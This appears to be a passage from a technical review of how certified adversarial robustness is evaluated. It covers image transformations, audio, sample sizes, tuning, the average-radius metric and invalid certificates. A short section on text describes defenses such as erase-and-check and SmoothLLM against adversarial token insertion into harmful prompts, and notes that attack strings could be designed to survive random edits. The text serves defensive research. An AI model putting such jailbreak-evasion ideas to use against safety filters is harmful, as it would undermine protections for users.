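Rotation is harder because a computer has to blend neighbouring pixels to fill the new grid. Rotating an image by 10° and then by 20° does not give quite the same picture as rotating it by 30°. Li and colleagues certify a range of angles as follows:

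1. Rotate the image to many angles spread across the range. On CIFAR-10 they used 556.
2. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of these samples, using a limit on how fast the pixels can change with the angle.
3. Certify each sample with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, and check that the predicted class is correct and the certified radius exceeds M.

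If every sample passes, the certified balls together cover every angle in the range. Repeated tests do not raise the chance of a false certificate here, although they usually do. If the claim is false, at least one sample should fail, and it passes with probability at most α.

The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images as percentages. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that search for a bad setting of the transformation.

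| Transformation | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy | Undefended model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |

The benefit varies a lot between transformations. For brightness, the certified model is far better than the undefended one, and the two bounds on its true robust accuracy are only 0.4 points apart. For rotation and scaling, certification provides a proof but little or no measured protection. Under attack, the certified model does barely better than an ordinary network on rotation and worse on scaling, because training for certificates lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

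A model certified separately for rotation and for brightness may still fail on an image that is both rotated and brighter, so Li and colleagues certify combinations of transformations as well. They also allow additional ℓ2 changes of length up to 0.05, to cover attackers who don't perform the transformation exactly. On CIFAR-10, this lowers certified accuracy from 61.4% to 55.2% for rotations of up to 30° combined with brightness changes of up to 20%.

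The noise level matters as much here as it does for norm balls. For rotation on ImageNet, pixel noise of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gave certified accuracies of 9.8%, 30.4% and 20.0%. For shifts of up to 100 pixels, random shifts with a standard deviation of 20 gave 0.0%, while 30 gave 50.0%. The 0.0% has the same cause as the zeros in the 2019 table, since 3.8 × 20 is 76 pixels, which is less than 100. Li and colleagues did not always use the most favourable setting in their main results. For shifts, they reported the 50.0%, although a standard deviation of 40 gave 55.4%.

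### Sound and the place where the noise goes

Researchers nearly always add noise to the colour values of images, but there is no such standard for sound. An audio classifier usually converts the waveform into log-mel features, a table of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares adding the noise before and after this conversion.

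Adding noise to the waveform and adding it to the features both produce valid certificates, but for different perturbation sets. The first covers small changes to the recording, such as interference at the microphone, and the second covers small changes to the table of energies. The conversion from waveform to features is nonlinear and cannot be reversed, so a ball around the features does not correspond to a ball around the waveform.

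Park and colleagues tested one-second spoken keywords and five-second environmental sounds. At σ = 0.02, smoothing the features certified 68.42% of the environmental sounds, and smoothing the waveform certified 65.53%. On the keywords, the figures were 91.59% for features and 92.10% for waveforms. These differences do not show which model is more robust to changes in a recording, because the feature certificates do not cover such changes. All four figures count every correctly classified clip with any radius above zero, so they are close to ordinary accuracies.

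The radii are also easy to misread. At σ = 0.0025, the median waveform radius was 0.007996 on both datasets. Park and colleagues rightly present this as a case in which equal radii can mean different things, but the medians match because both are at the ceiling. With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified at this σ is 0.0080. All the noisy copies of the median clip received the same prediction, so the radius mostly reflects how many copies the experimenters drew.

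The same radius is a smaller change relative to the recording for the environmental sounds than for the keywords. The recording's ℓ2 norm is about 16,000 times the radius for the keywords and about 35,000 times for the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues scaled all clips to the same average loudness, so the environmental clips, which last five times as long, have a larger norm. For the radius to mean something to a listener, authors have to report it relative to the signal.

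Clipping, a routine processing step, can also change what the certificate covers. When the system clipped the noisy waveform to values between −1 and 1, certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 fell from 92.25% to 80.05% on the keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% on the environmental sounds. Clipping altered the waveform by more than 200 times as much as the noise did, so it was mostly clipping the recording itself. Park and colleagues' derivation shows that clipping changes the classifier and leaves the perturbation set the same, although they say in one place that it changes the set. The certificate applies to a system that clips its input before classifying it, so it is useful only if the deployed system clips in the same way.

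### Text

A prompt to a language model has no colour values to shift slightly, so researchers have to define the permitted changes differently. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers attackers who insert tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) into a harmful request. A safety filter checks the full prompt and versions of it with some tokens erased, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

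Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system checks the full prompt, then the versions with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, whatever the attacker added. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system is certain to block the altered prompt. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the extra tokens, so it gives the same kind of guarantee as a norm-ball certificate.

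The number of checks depends on which insertions the guarantee covers. If the attacker may scatter three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the system has to check more than 166,000 versions. Each additional check gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee does not cover rephrased requests, because erasing tokens cannot restore the original.

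SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in the same year, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked. Its guarantee resembles that of randomized smoothing but assumes that the attack string stops working once a certain number of its characters change. If random changes disable the attack in 80% of copies, a majority vote over five copies blocks it 94% of the time. If the attacker finds a string that the changes disable in only 40% of copies, the figure falls to 32%.

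The guarantee therefore depends on which attack the author considers. An author can measure how easily random edits break known attack strings, but a new attack could be designed to survive such edits. Testing SmoothLLM with a fragile string gives a strong guarantee, just as testing an ordinary defense with a weak attack gives high accuracy.

### Whether ℓp certificates are worth having

All of this supports an old complaint about certificates for ℓp balls, which are defined by norms such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe the complaint, before answering it, in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* It holds that the threat model is too weak because real attackers have no reason to stay within a small ball. It also holds that the model is too strong because it gives the attacker complete control over every input value. An attacker with a sticker, for example,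 doesn't have to stay within a small ball and can't control the whole input. Mangal and colleagues also concede that few practitioners use certified defenses, and that companies deploy models that remain open to adversarial examples.

Proponents of ℓp robustness reply that it is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, because a model that changes its answer after a change nobody can see is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. They also argue that a proof about all images with the same meaning is impossible because nobody can write down that set, whereas a norm ball has an exact definition. They regard ℓp robustness as a foundation for other kinds of robustness.

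Li and colleagues' work on rotation supports the last point. Their certifier relies on an ordinary ℓ2 certificate around each sampled angle, and some of their ImageNet models started from networks that other researchers had trained for ℓ2 certificates. It also weakens the point about meaning, since it shows that researchers can define and certify at least some changes that preserve a picture's content.

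The argument about a minimum requirement works only for small radii. It is hard to think of a reason for a model to change its answer within an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on photographs, but within 0.4 on MNIST a good model sometimes has to. Mangal and colleagues make a related argument that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict in theory, provided that images of different classes are far enough apart for the chosen radius. At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, this condition fails for every pair of classes because the balls around any two images overlap.

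Even where the argument holds, it shows only that ℓp robustness is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. An author who claims to protect a camera or a microphone still has to show that the certified changes include those an attacker can make there. Park and colleagues recommend first choosing a perturbation model that fits the application, then deciding where to add the noise. Authors who do this can no longer pick whichever norm and radius suit their method.

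## Choosing the test inputs, the training settings and the summary number

Once the norm, radius and noise level are fixed, it is clear what each certificate covers. The author still has to decide which test images to certify, how carefully to tune each method, and how to turn thousands of certificates into one summary number. These decisions cannot make a certificate false, but they can change which method appears best.

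### Certifying a sample

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image in 2019, so their sample of 500 images takes about 15 hours. CIFAR-10 images took 15 seconds each, so the full test set of 10,000 takes about 42 hours for each noise level.

A result from a sample differs by chance from the result for all images. If m randomly chosen images give a certified accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

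1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m).

With 500 images and a result near 50%, this margin is 4.4 percentage points in either direction, so the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported at radius 0.5 is consistent with anything from about 45% to 53% on the full set. Lowering α or drawing more noisy copies doesn't narrow the margin, because both concern the certificate for a single image. Only testing more images narrows it, and halving it takes four times as many.

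Studies of models that take a lot of compute to run use even smaller samples. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies smoothing to language models that sort records of network traffic into normal activity and several kinds of attack. Each noisy copy requires running a model with eight billion parameters, so Li drew 200 copies per record and certified 40 records per class, or all of them if the test set had fewer. The table compares this with other work.

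| Work | Inputs certified | 95% margin near 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | ±1.0 |
| Mao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | ±1.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | 500 | ±4.4 |
| *TSS*, ImageNet | 500 | ±4.4 |
| *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, ImageNet | 250 | ±6.2 |
| Li, three traffic datasets | 120 to 168 | ±7.6 to ±8.9 |

Li gives 95% intervals for the main results, such as 69% to 82% for a certified accuracy of 76%.

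### Comparing two methods on the same images

New methods often lead older ones by only a few percentage points. Suppose an older method certifies 250 of 500 images and a new one certifies 260, a lead of 2 points. If the two methods ran on different random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 6.2 points, so the lead is weak evidence that the new method is better.

If both methods ran on the same images, a paired comparison is possible. Images that both methods certify, or that neither certifies, don't favour either one. Only the disagreements matter, and if the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The same lead of 10 images can then be strong evidence or almost none:

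| Only the new method certifies | Only the old method certifies | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 55 | 45 | 37% |

Readers cannot tell from 50% and 52% alone which row applies, so authors should publish the two counts of disagreements. In one of Li's comparisons, the new method certifies 68% of 160 records and a fairly trained baseline certifies 64%. This lead of about six records would be convincing only if nearly all the disagreements favored the new method.

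Certification results can differ between networks on only a small share of test images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, each trained for certification by a different method, on the 10,000 MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. All six were certified on 9,180 images and none on 452. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and zero. The results differed on only the remaining 368 images, so a paired comparison removes most of the chance variation. But a random sample of 500 images would contain only about 18 of those 368, and only those 18 would distinguish the networks.

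### When the author picks the sample

The margin of error assumes that the author chose the sample without looking at the results. If certified accuracy is near 50%, an author who draws ten random samples of 500 images and reports only the highest result will overstate accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points on average. Every certificate in the reported sample is valid, and readers cannot tell from the published figure that the other nine samples existed.

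A simple rule, such as taking every hundredth ImageNet validation image, leaves little room to pick favorable test inputs. Reusing the sample from an earlier paper does the same, and also allows paired comparisons with that paper's results. Li drew each sample once from held-out data with a stated random seed, and says that the samples were not used for tuning or model selection. Others can redraw the same sample from a published seed, but they can't tell from it whether the author tried other seeds.

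Samples of this size can also miss whole classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 500 images leave out at least half of them.

### The denominator

Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the certifier succeeds on 420 of those 700. The usual definition of certified accuracy divides by all the test images, which gives 42%. Dividing by only the correctly classified images gives 60%. Both figures are correct, but the second ignores the 300 images that the model got wrong.

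Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network certifies 64.41% of all test images and their IBP network certifies 55.99%. Of the images that each network classifies correctly, MTL-IBP certifies 81.7% and IBP certifies 83.0%. The IBP network appears slightly better on the second measure because it misclassifies more of the difficult images, and that measure excludes misclassified images.

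Leaving out abstentions has a similar effect. One of Li's baselines abstained on 68% of records and certified 4% of all records at radius 0.05. Dividing by only the records it answered would raise the 4% to about 12%. Cohen and colleagues count every abstention as a failure, as does Li when calculating certified accuracy. But Li's median certified radius excludes abstentions, so abstaining on difficult records could raise it.

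An attack result is also hard to compare with a certified one when the two percentages have different denominators. One row of a table in Li's paper lists 98.4% robustness under attack and 81.7% certified accuracy. The first figure is a share of the records that the model classified correctly before the attack, and the second is a share of all records. Li warns that this difference alone would tend to make the attack figure higher. The model classifies about 88% of the records correctly, so expressing both figures as shares of all records would shrink the gap from 17 points to about 5. Li also notes that the attack and the certificate use different norms, so even the corrected figures don't bound the same quantity.

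Readers can sometimes work out the denominator from the reported figures. Li says that the certified accuracies are averages over classes, which would give rare classes extra weight. One dataset has four classes with 40 records each and a fifth with only 8, so an average over its classes would have to be a multiple of 0.5%. The paper reports 75.6%, which is 127 out of 168. The figures for this dataset are therefore shares of all the records, despite Li's description.

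### Counting timeouts

When the certifier runs out of time on an image, the author should keep that image in the denominator, count it as not certified, and report the number of timeouts separately.

Suppose a network misclassifies 300 of 1,000 images. Of the other 700, a complete certifier proves 420 robust, finds adversarial examples for 180 and runs out of time on 100. Certified accuracy is 42%. Readers who also know the number of timeouts can work out that true robust accuracy on these images is at most 52%.

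An author who drops the timeouts would report 420 out of 900, or 46.7%. Suppose that with a shorter time limit, the certifier proves only 400 images robust, finds adversarial examples for 120 and leaves 180 undecided. Dropping the timeouts now gives 400 out of 820, or 48.8%. The reported robustness rises because the certifier did less computation. Weak attacks have the same effect, which certificates are supposed to remove.

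Timeouts can also mean that a result is based on very few images. Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about zero for their adversarially trained networks, but this result is based on only ten images. Stopping early was reasonable, because testing all 10,000 images at 1,000 seconds each could have taken 116 days per network. But even if the ten images were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true certified accuracy as high as 26%.

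### Tuning the baseline

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the strength of regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting) and the weight of the certified loss. Authors have much more reason to search hard for good settings for their own method than for the methods they compare it with. If they copy a baseline's result from an earlier paper, they don't tune it at all.

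Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods for ℓ∞ robustness with the same codebase and certifier and a systematic search for settings. The table shows a newer method's lead over an older one, in percentage points of certified accuracy, in the original papers and after retraining. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

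| Dataset and radius | Older method | Newer method | Lead as published | Lead after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | TAPS | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | MTL-IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | MTL-IBP | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | SABR | 2.53 | −1.18 |

On MNIST the remaining lead is 15 images out of 10,000. Mao and colleagues express the same change in terms of errors. IBP failed to certify 8.15% more images than the best newer method in the published results, and 2.48% more after retraining. On TinyImageNet the ranking reverses. SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, grew from 1.75 points to 2.75.

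These changes come partly from tuning, but also from the original papers' use of different certifiers and from faults in some of their code. Mao and colleagues found problems with batch normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch of images. Some programs computed these statistics on fragments of a batch, and some changed them partway through a training step. Neither problem was described in the papers, and Mao and colleagues say that only a careful reading of the code would have uncovered them.

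They examined only deterministic methods, but suspect that research on randomized smoothing has the same problem, because its papers differ in architecture, training and noise.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most certified training methods have a setting that trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, so even careful tuning requires choosing a balance between them. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network on TinyImageNet has a certified accuracy 1.64 points higher than the original paper reported, but its ordinary accuracy is 1.59 points lower. The difference could come from better training or just from a different balance between the two accuracies.

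Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared methods over the whole trade-off. For each method they looked for a Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network found is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. Their procedure had three steps:

1. A search program proposed settings, trained a network with them, and used the results so far to choose the next settings. It trained 100 networks in each of three runs, so every method had 300 attempts per benchmark.
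2. During the search, fast incomplete certifiers provided a stand-in for certified accuracy, because running branch and bound on every network would have taken too long.
3. Branch and bound then certified the best networks, with 1,000 seconds per image. Where several networks had almost the same two accuracies, the program certified only one.

The search covered settings that earlier papers had fixed or abandoned. It also required minimum accuracies, such as 60% ordinary and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to avoid spending time on networks that were strong in only one respect. Because the fast certifiers guided the search, it could overlook networks that only branch and bound can certify well, such as Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network.

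The new fronts beat almost all the published results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than a point in both ordinary and certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points in ordinary accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the search rarely found higher certified accuracy, but it often found similar certified accuracy with higher ordinary accuracy.

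This changes the apparent progress most at 8/255, where all four methods contribute networks to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when ordinary accuracy matters more, and SABR and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does, but the differences are modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. At the smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP reach the combined front, so they still outperform the older methods when all four are tuned equally.

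The baselines were weak partly because later researchers had dropped IBP's gradual shift from the ordinary training loss to the certified one, which they considered unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that this shift was essential for getting the best trade-offs from IBP and CROWN-IBP. They also found that cutting the number of tuning attempts hurt the fronts considerably more than shortening the certifier's time limit. An author with limited computing time should therefore spend it on tuning every method before trying to certify a few more images.

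### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images in their main comparison, a practice they call clearly problematic. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside as a validation set, tuning on those images and using the test images only for the final evaluation. For every method, the front tuned on the test images was strictly better than the front tuned on the validation set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

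Some of the difference may instead come from training on fewer images. Setting aside a fifth of the training images leaves 40,000 of the 50,000, unless the developer retrains the chosen network on all of them.

At a certified accuracy near 64%, a network's score on 10,000 images varies by chance with a standard deviation of about half a point. If 300 networks were equally good and their errors were independent, luck would raise the best score by roughly 1.4 points on average. The real effect should be smaller, because many settings are clearly worse than the best and certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Still, 1.4 points is larger than many leads papers report. Under the same assumptions, tuning on only 500 images could add more than six points.

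Tuning on test images doesn't invalidate any certificates. If the certifier is sound, the network is robust on every certified image. But tuning makes the certified share of the test images an unreliable estimate of the share of new images that the certifier will handle.

### The average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarise a model by its average certified radius, which is the sum of the certified radii of the correctly classified test images divided by the total number of test images. An error or an abstention therefore counts as zero. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. It does not require choosing a radius, but a large gain on a few images can outweigh losses on many others.

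Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Such a classifier is right on every image of one class, and it gives the same answer for all noisy copies of each image. Each image of that class therefore gets the largest radius that the number of copies allows, and this maximum grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

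The theorem is less of a problem in practice because the ceiling grows very slowly with the number of copies. With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, and the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's average is 0.38σ. At σ = 1, it would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image to beat the best average in Sun and colleagues' results, 0.844. But raising σ to 2.5 lifts its average to 0.95 without more copies, since noise never changes a constant answer. Average certified radii are therefore comparable only between models with the same σ, and papers usually list them that way.

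With few classes, the problem appears at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always gives the same answer. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Their average certified radii depend on the number of copies n, and the last row extends the example to the usual sample size:

| Noisy copies n | Constant answer | Right on 90% of copies of every image |
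|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking reverses twice between 50 and 200 copies, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. This is the more serious problem, because the constant classifier gets half the images wrong, while the smoothed version of the other classifier gets every image right and is robust at a radius of 1.28.

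The cause is the shape of the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 1 and with 100,000 copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius. On a difficult image, p_A has to rise from 0 to 0.76 to add the same amount, and a rise from 0 to 0.5 adds nothing. A developer who wants a high average therefore gains more from making the model more certain about easy images than from improving it on difficult ones.

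### A record score from easy images

Sun and colleagues tested this by designing a training method to exploit the weakness. They started with ordinary training on noisy images and made three changes. After a warm-up period, they discarded training images with low p_A. They then showed the network the remaining images with larger estimated radii more often. Finally, they searched for noise of the same overall length that would make the network fail, so that it could learn even from easy images.

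The method achieved the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. The table compares it at σ = 0.5 with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best of the earlier methods in the comparison. The columns after the average give accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | Average certified radius | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
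| Plain noisy images | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The record-setting network's classification accuracy is 9.4 percentage points lower than with plain training, but it certifies three times as many images at radius 1.5. On ImageNet, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' improvement over plain training.

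These results show that a developer can reach a record average without trying to make the model robust on difficult images. The earlier gains may still be useful, since more certificates at radius 1.5 help someone who needs that radius, and Sun and colleagues say that the field has made progress.

Testing the steps separately also gives mixed evidence that neglecting difficult images causes the loss of accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding those images alone lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 points, and certified accuracy rose at every radius reported up to 0.75. The search for harmful noise alone lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.6 points. But at σ = 1.0, discarding the images lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.7 points.

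The size of the improvement depends on the baseline here too. For plain training at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues report an average of 0.562 in their main comparison and 0.525 in their tests of the separate steps. The higher figure probably comes from showing the network four noisy copies of each image during training instead of one. Using the weaker baseline would increase CAT-RS's apparent gain from 0.195 to 0.232.

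### How papers have used the average

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten proposed a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported the average certified radius, and seven of those eight did not show higher certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues infer from the results that these seven rested their claim on the average alone, though a paper may also have pointed to particular radii at which its method won. Still, the count shows how often papers used the average to rank two models when each was better at some radii.

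They suggest two replacements. If all the papers use the same number of copies and the same α, authors can report certified accuracy at several radii, with the best σ for each. If those settings vary, authors can use many copies to estimate p_A, the probability of the correct class, for each test image and publish the distribution. One model then ranks above another if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images has a p_A of at least p. The higher-ranked model should have higher certified accuracy at every radius, however many copies the certifier draws.

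The drawback is that many pairs of models have no ranking. On CIFAR-10, plain noisy training can't be ranked against the specialised methods, because it has the highest ordinary accuracy at all three noise levels but they certify more images at large radii. Leaving them unranked may be correct, but an operator who has to choose a model still needs to decide which radius matters.

At a fixed σ, the distribution contains the same information as a full curve of certified accuracy against radius, since each p_A corresponds to one radius. It can't directly compare models with different noise levels, because the same p_A then gives different radii, and it doesn't apply to deterministic certificates. The ranking rule also ignores p_A values below 0.5, so raising p_A on a difficult image from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't improve a model's ranking, although a plot of the full distribution would show the change.

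Checking the certificates would not expose any of these problems. The constant classifier's certificates are all true, and so are those of an under-tuned baseline or a favourable sample of images. Each certificate supports a claim about one model on one image, so a comparison can mislead even if every certificate in it is true. Authors could make most comparisons checkable by publishing each test image's true class, prediction, certified radius and any timeout. Readers could then change the denominator, count the disagreements between two methods, or calculate certified accuracy at another radius. They still couldn't see how many samples or settings the authors had tried before choosing the ones in the paper.

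## Checking that the certificates are valid

Certified accuracy means little if the certificates are false, even when it is carefully tuned and fully reported. A valid certificate requires a theorem that covers the classifier, sufficiently accurate arithmetic, and a program without serious bugs. A mistake in any of these is hard to see in the results because the certifier still prints a radius for each image.

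### A noise level that depends on the input

The smoothing theorem requires a constant σ, but in 2020 and 2021 several groups tried to vary it. They wanted to use little noise for images near a decision boundary and a lot for images far from one, where a small σ would limit the certified radius. In three papers, they searched at each test image for the σ that gave the largest radius and put it into the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They reported large improvements, but Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that the resulting radii are not valid.

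Their counterexample is two-dimensional. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. Suppose the certifier is working on the point (50, 0). Hardly any noisy copies land in the circle, so a larger σ gives a larger radius, and the search raises σ as far as its settings allow. At σ = 20, for example, about 0.005% of the copies land in the circle and the formula gives a radius of 77, which covers the origin, 50 away.

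At the origin, however, the procedure runs a new search. If it starts at σ = 0.25, more than 99.9% of the copies land inside the circle, and reducing σ increases the radius. The search therefore keeps σ small and the smoothed classifier returns class 1, so the certificate at (50, 0) is false.

The same certificate would have been true if σ had been 20 everywhere. Only about 0.1% of the noisy copies of the origin would then land in the circle, so the answer at the origin would also be class 0. The theorem assumes that the two noise clouds have equal width, but the search produces clouds of different widths.

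### What a valid correction costs

With equal widths, the worst base classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. Súkeník and colleagues prove that if the noise level is σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x′, the worst boundary is a sphere. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst classifier returns the wrong class inside a ball centred at

x + (x′ − x)·σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²),

which lies beyond x′. If σ₁ is larger, the worst classifier returns the wrong class outside a ball centred on the other side of x. No simple formula gives the share of a noise cloud that falls in such a ball, but software can compute it from a standard distribution, the noncentral chi-squared. The certificate covers x′ if the wrong class has less than half of the cloud there.

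A certifier cannot repeat this calculation for every x′, so Súkeník and colleagues require σ to change slowly:

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖.

At distance R from x, the noise level then lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). They prove that the worst case is always one of these two extremes, so the certifier only has to test both at each distance. It certifies the largest radius up to which both tests succeed.

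This radius is never larger than the one from the constant-σ formula with the same σ₀ and p_A. In high dimensions it also allows almost no variation in σ, because σ can be inferred from the length of the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has length about 27.7, varying by only about 0.35 between draws, while noise with σ = 0.45 has length about 24.9. A base classifier could return class A on points more than 26.3 away from x and class B on closer points. It would then classify nearly every noisy sample as A at x, where σ = 0.5, but as B at a neighbouring point where σ = 0.45, however close the two points are.

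The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ at which Súkeník and colleagues' theory leaves any chance of a certificate:

| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 and σ = 0.5, the constant-σ formula gives a radius of 1.55. If σ varies, certifying even a radius of 1 requires σ to be at least about 0.477 at every point within that distance. The real limit is stricter, because the ratios in the table apply when x′ is right next to x, and they rise towards 1 as x′ moves away.

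Súkeník and colleagues tested a valid method of varying σ on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It based σ on an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, and σ could change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. The method did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, was generally worse at 0.5, and made no significant difference to ordinary accuracy. They conclude that varying σ has limited potential. They could not compute the radii reliably for ImageNet.

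One of the earlier groups acknowledged the error and proposed a repair. Their system stores every image it has certified and the ball around it. A later image that falls inside an earlier ball gets the earlier answer, and the system shrinks new balls so that they don't overlap old ones. Certificates within a session therefore cannot contradict one another. But the answers depend on the order in which images arrive, so two phones running the same model could issue contradictory certificates.

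Súkeník and colleagues also point out that this rule makes the smoothing formula unnecessary. The CIFAR-10 test images are so far apart that, by their estimate, an author could give all 10,000 of them a radius of 4 or 5 without causing an overlap. Consistency across a test set is therefore very weak evidence that certificates are true. A reader of a smoothing paper learns more by checking whether σ depends on the test image and, if it does, which theorem covers that case.

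### Rounding

Even a correct theorem is usually a theorem about real numbers, and computers round. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216, because the format has no way to store 16,777,217. Suppose a network contains a unit that computes

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

and its margin is this unit minus 0.5. Over the real numbers the margin is always 0.5, so a proof of robustness is correct. A computer that adds from left to right gets 0 for the unit and −0.5 for the margin, and returns the wrong class. A computer that cancels the two large numbers first gets the right answer.

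Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a unit, but someone who supplies a network could build one in. Someone who controls only the input can look for images so close to a decision boundary that rounding decides the class, as Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein did in 2022. Their attacks worked best against linear classifiers, for which the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary, leaving no margin for rounding error. On random linear classifiers, more than half of their attacks found a misclassified input within the certified radius. They also broke some certificates for neural networks on MNIST, though less often.

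An early version of their paper also reported successful attacks on smoothed classifiers, for up to 2% of CIFAR-10 images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce those results, but in the same year they showed in a different way that rounding can make smoothing certificates invalid. In their example, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8.

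A simplified decimal example shows how this can happen. Suppose the computer stores noise to two decimal places and the inputs are x = 0.500 and x′ = 0.505. Every noisy copy of x then has a 0 in the third decimal place, and every noisy copy of x′ has a 5. A base classifier that returns A for a 0 and B for a 5 gives the same answer on all 100,000 copies of x, so CERTIFY returns its maximum radius of about 3.8σ, even though the answer changes at a distance of 0.005. True Gaussian noise can take any value, so the classifier could not use the third decimal place to tell x from x′.

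Rounding in binary leaves similar traces in the last digits of a noisy image. A network trained on photographs is probably unaffected by them, and Voráček and Hein's results support this. Their procedure is sound despite rounding and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave matching certificates at essentially the same speed, so researchers who use smoothing can adopt it to remove this doubt.

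For bound propagation, the usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example above, a certifier that adds from left to right stores the range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 after the addition and 0 to 2 after the subtraction. The final range contains both the real value, 1, and the computer's value, 0. But a certifier that cancels the large numbers first gets exactly 1, with no rounding. Its bound is correct for the real-number network but excludes the 0 that a computer gets by adding from left to right.

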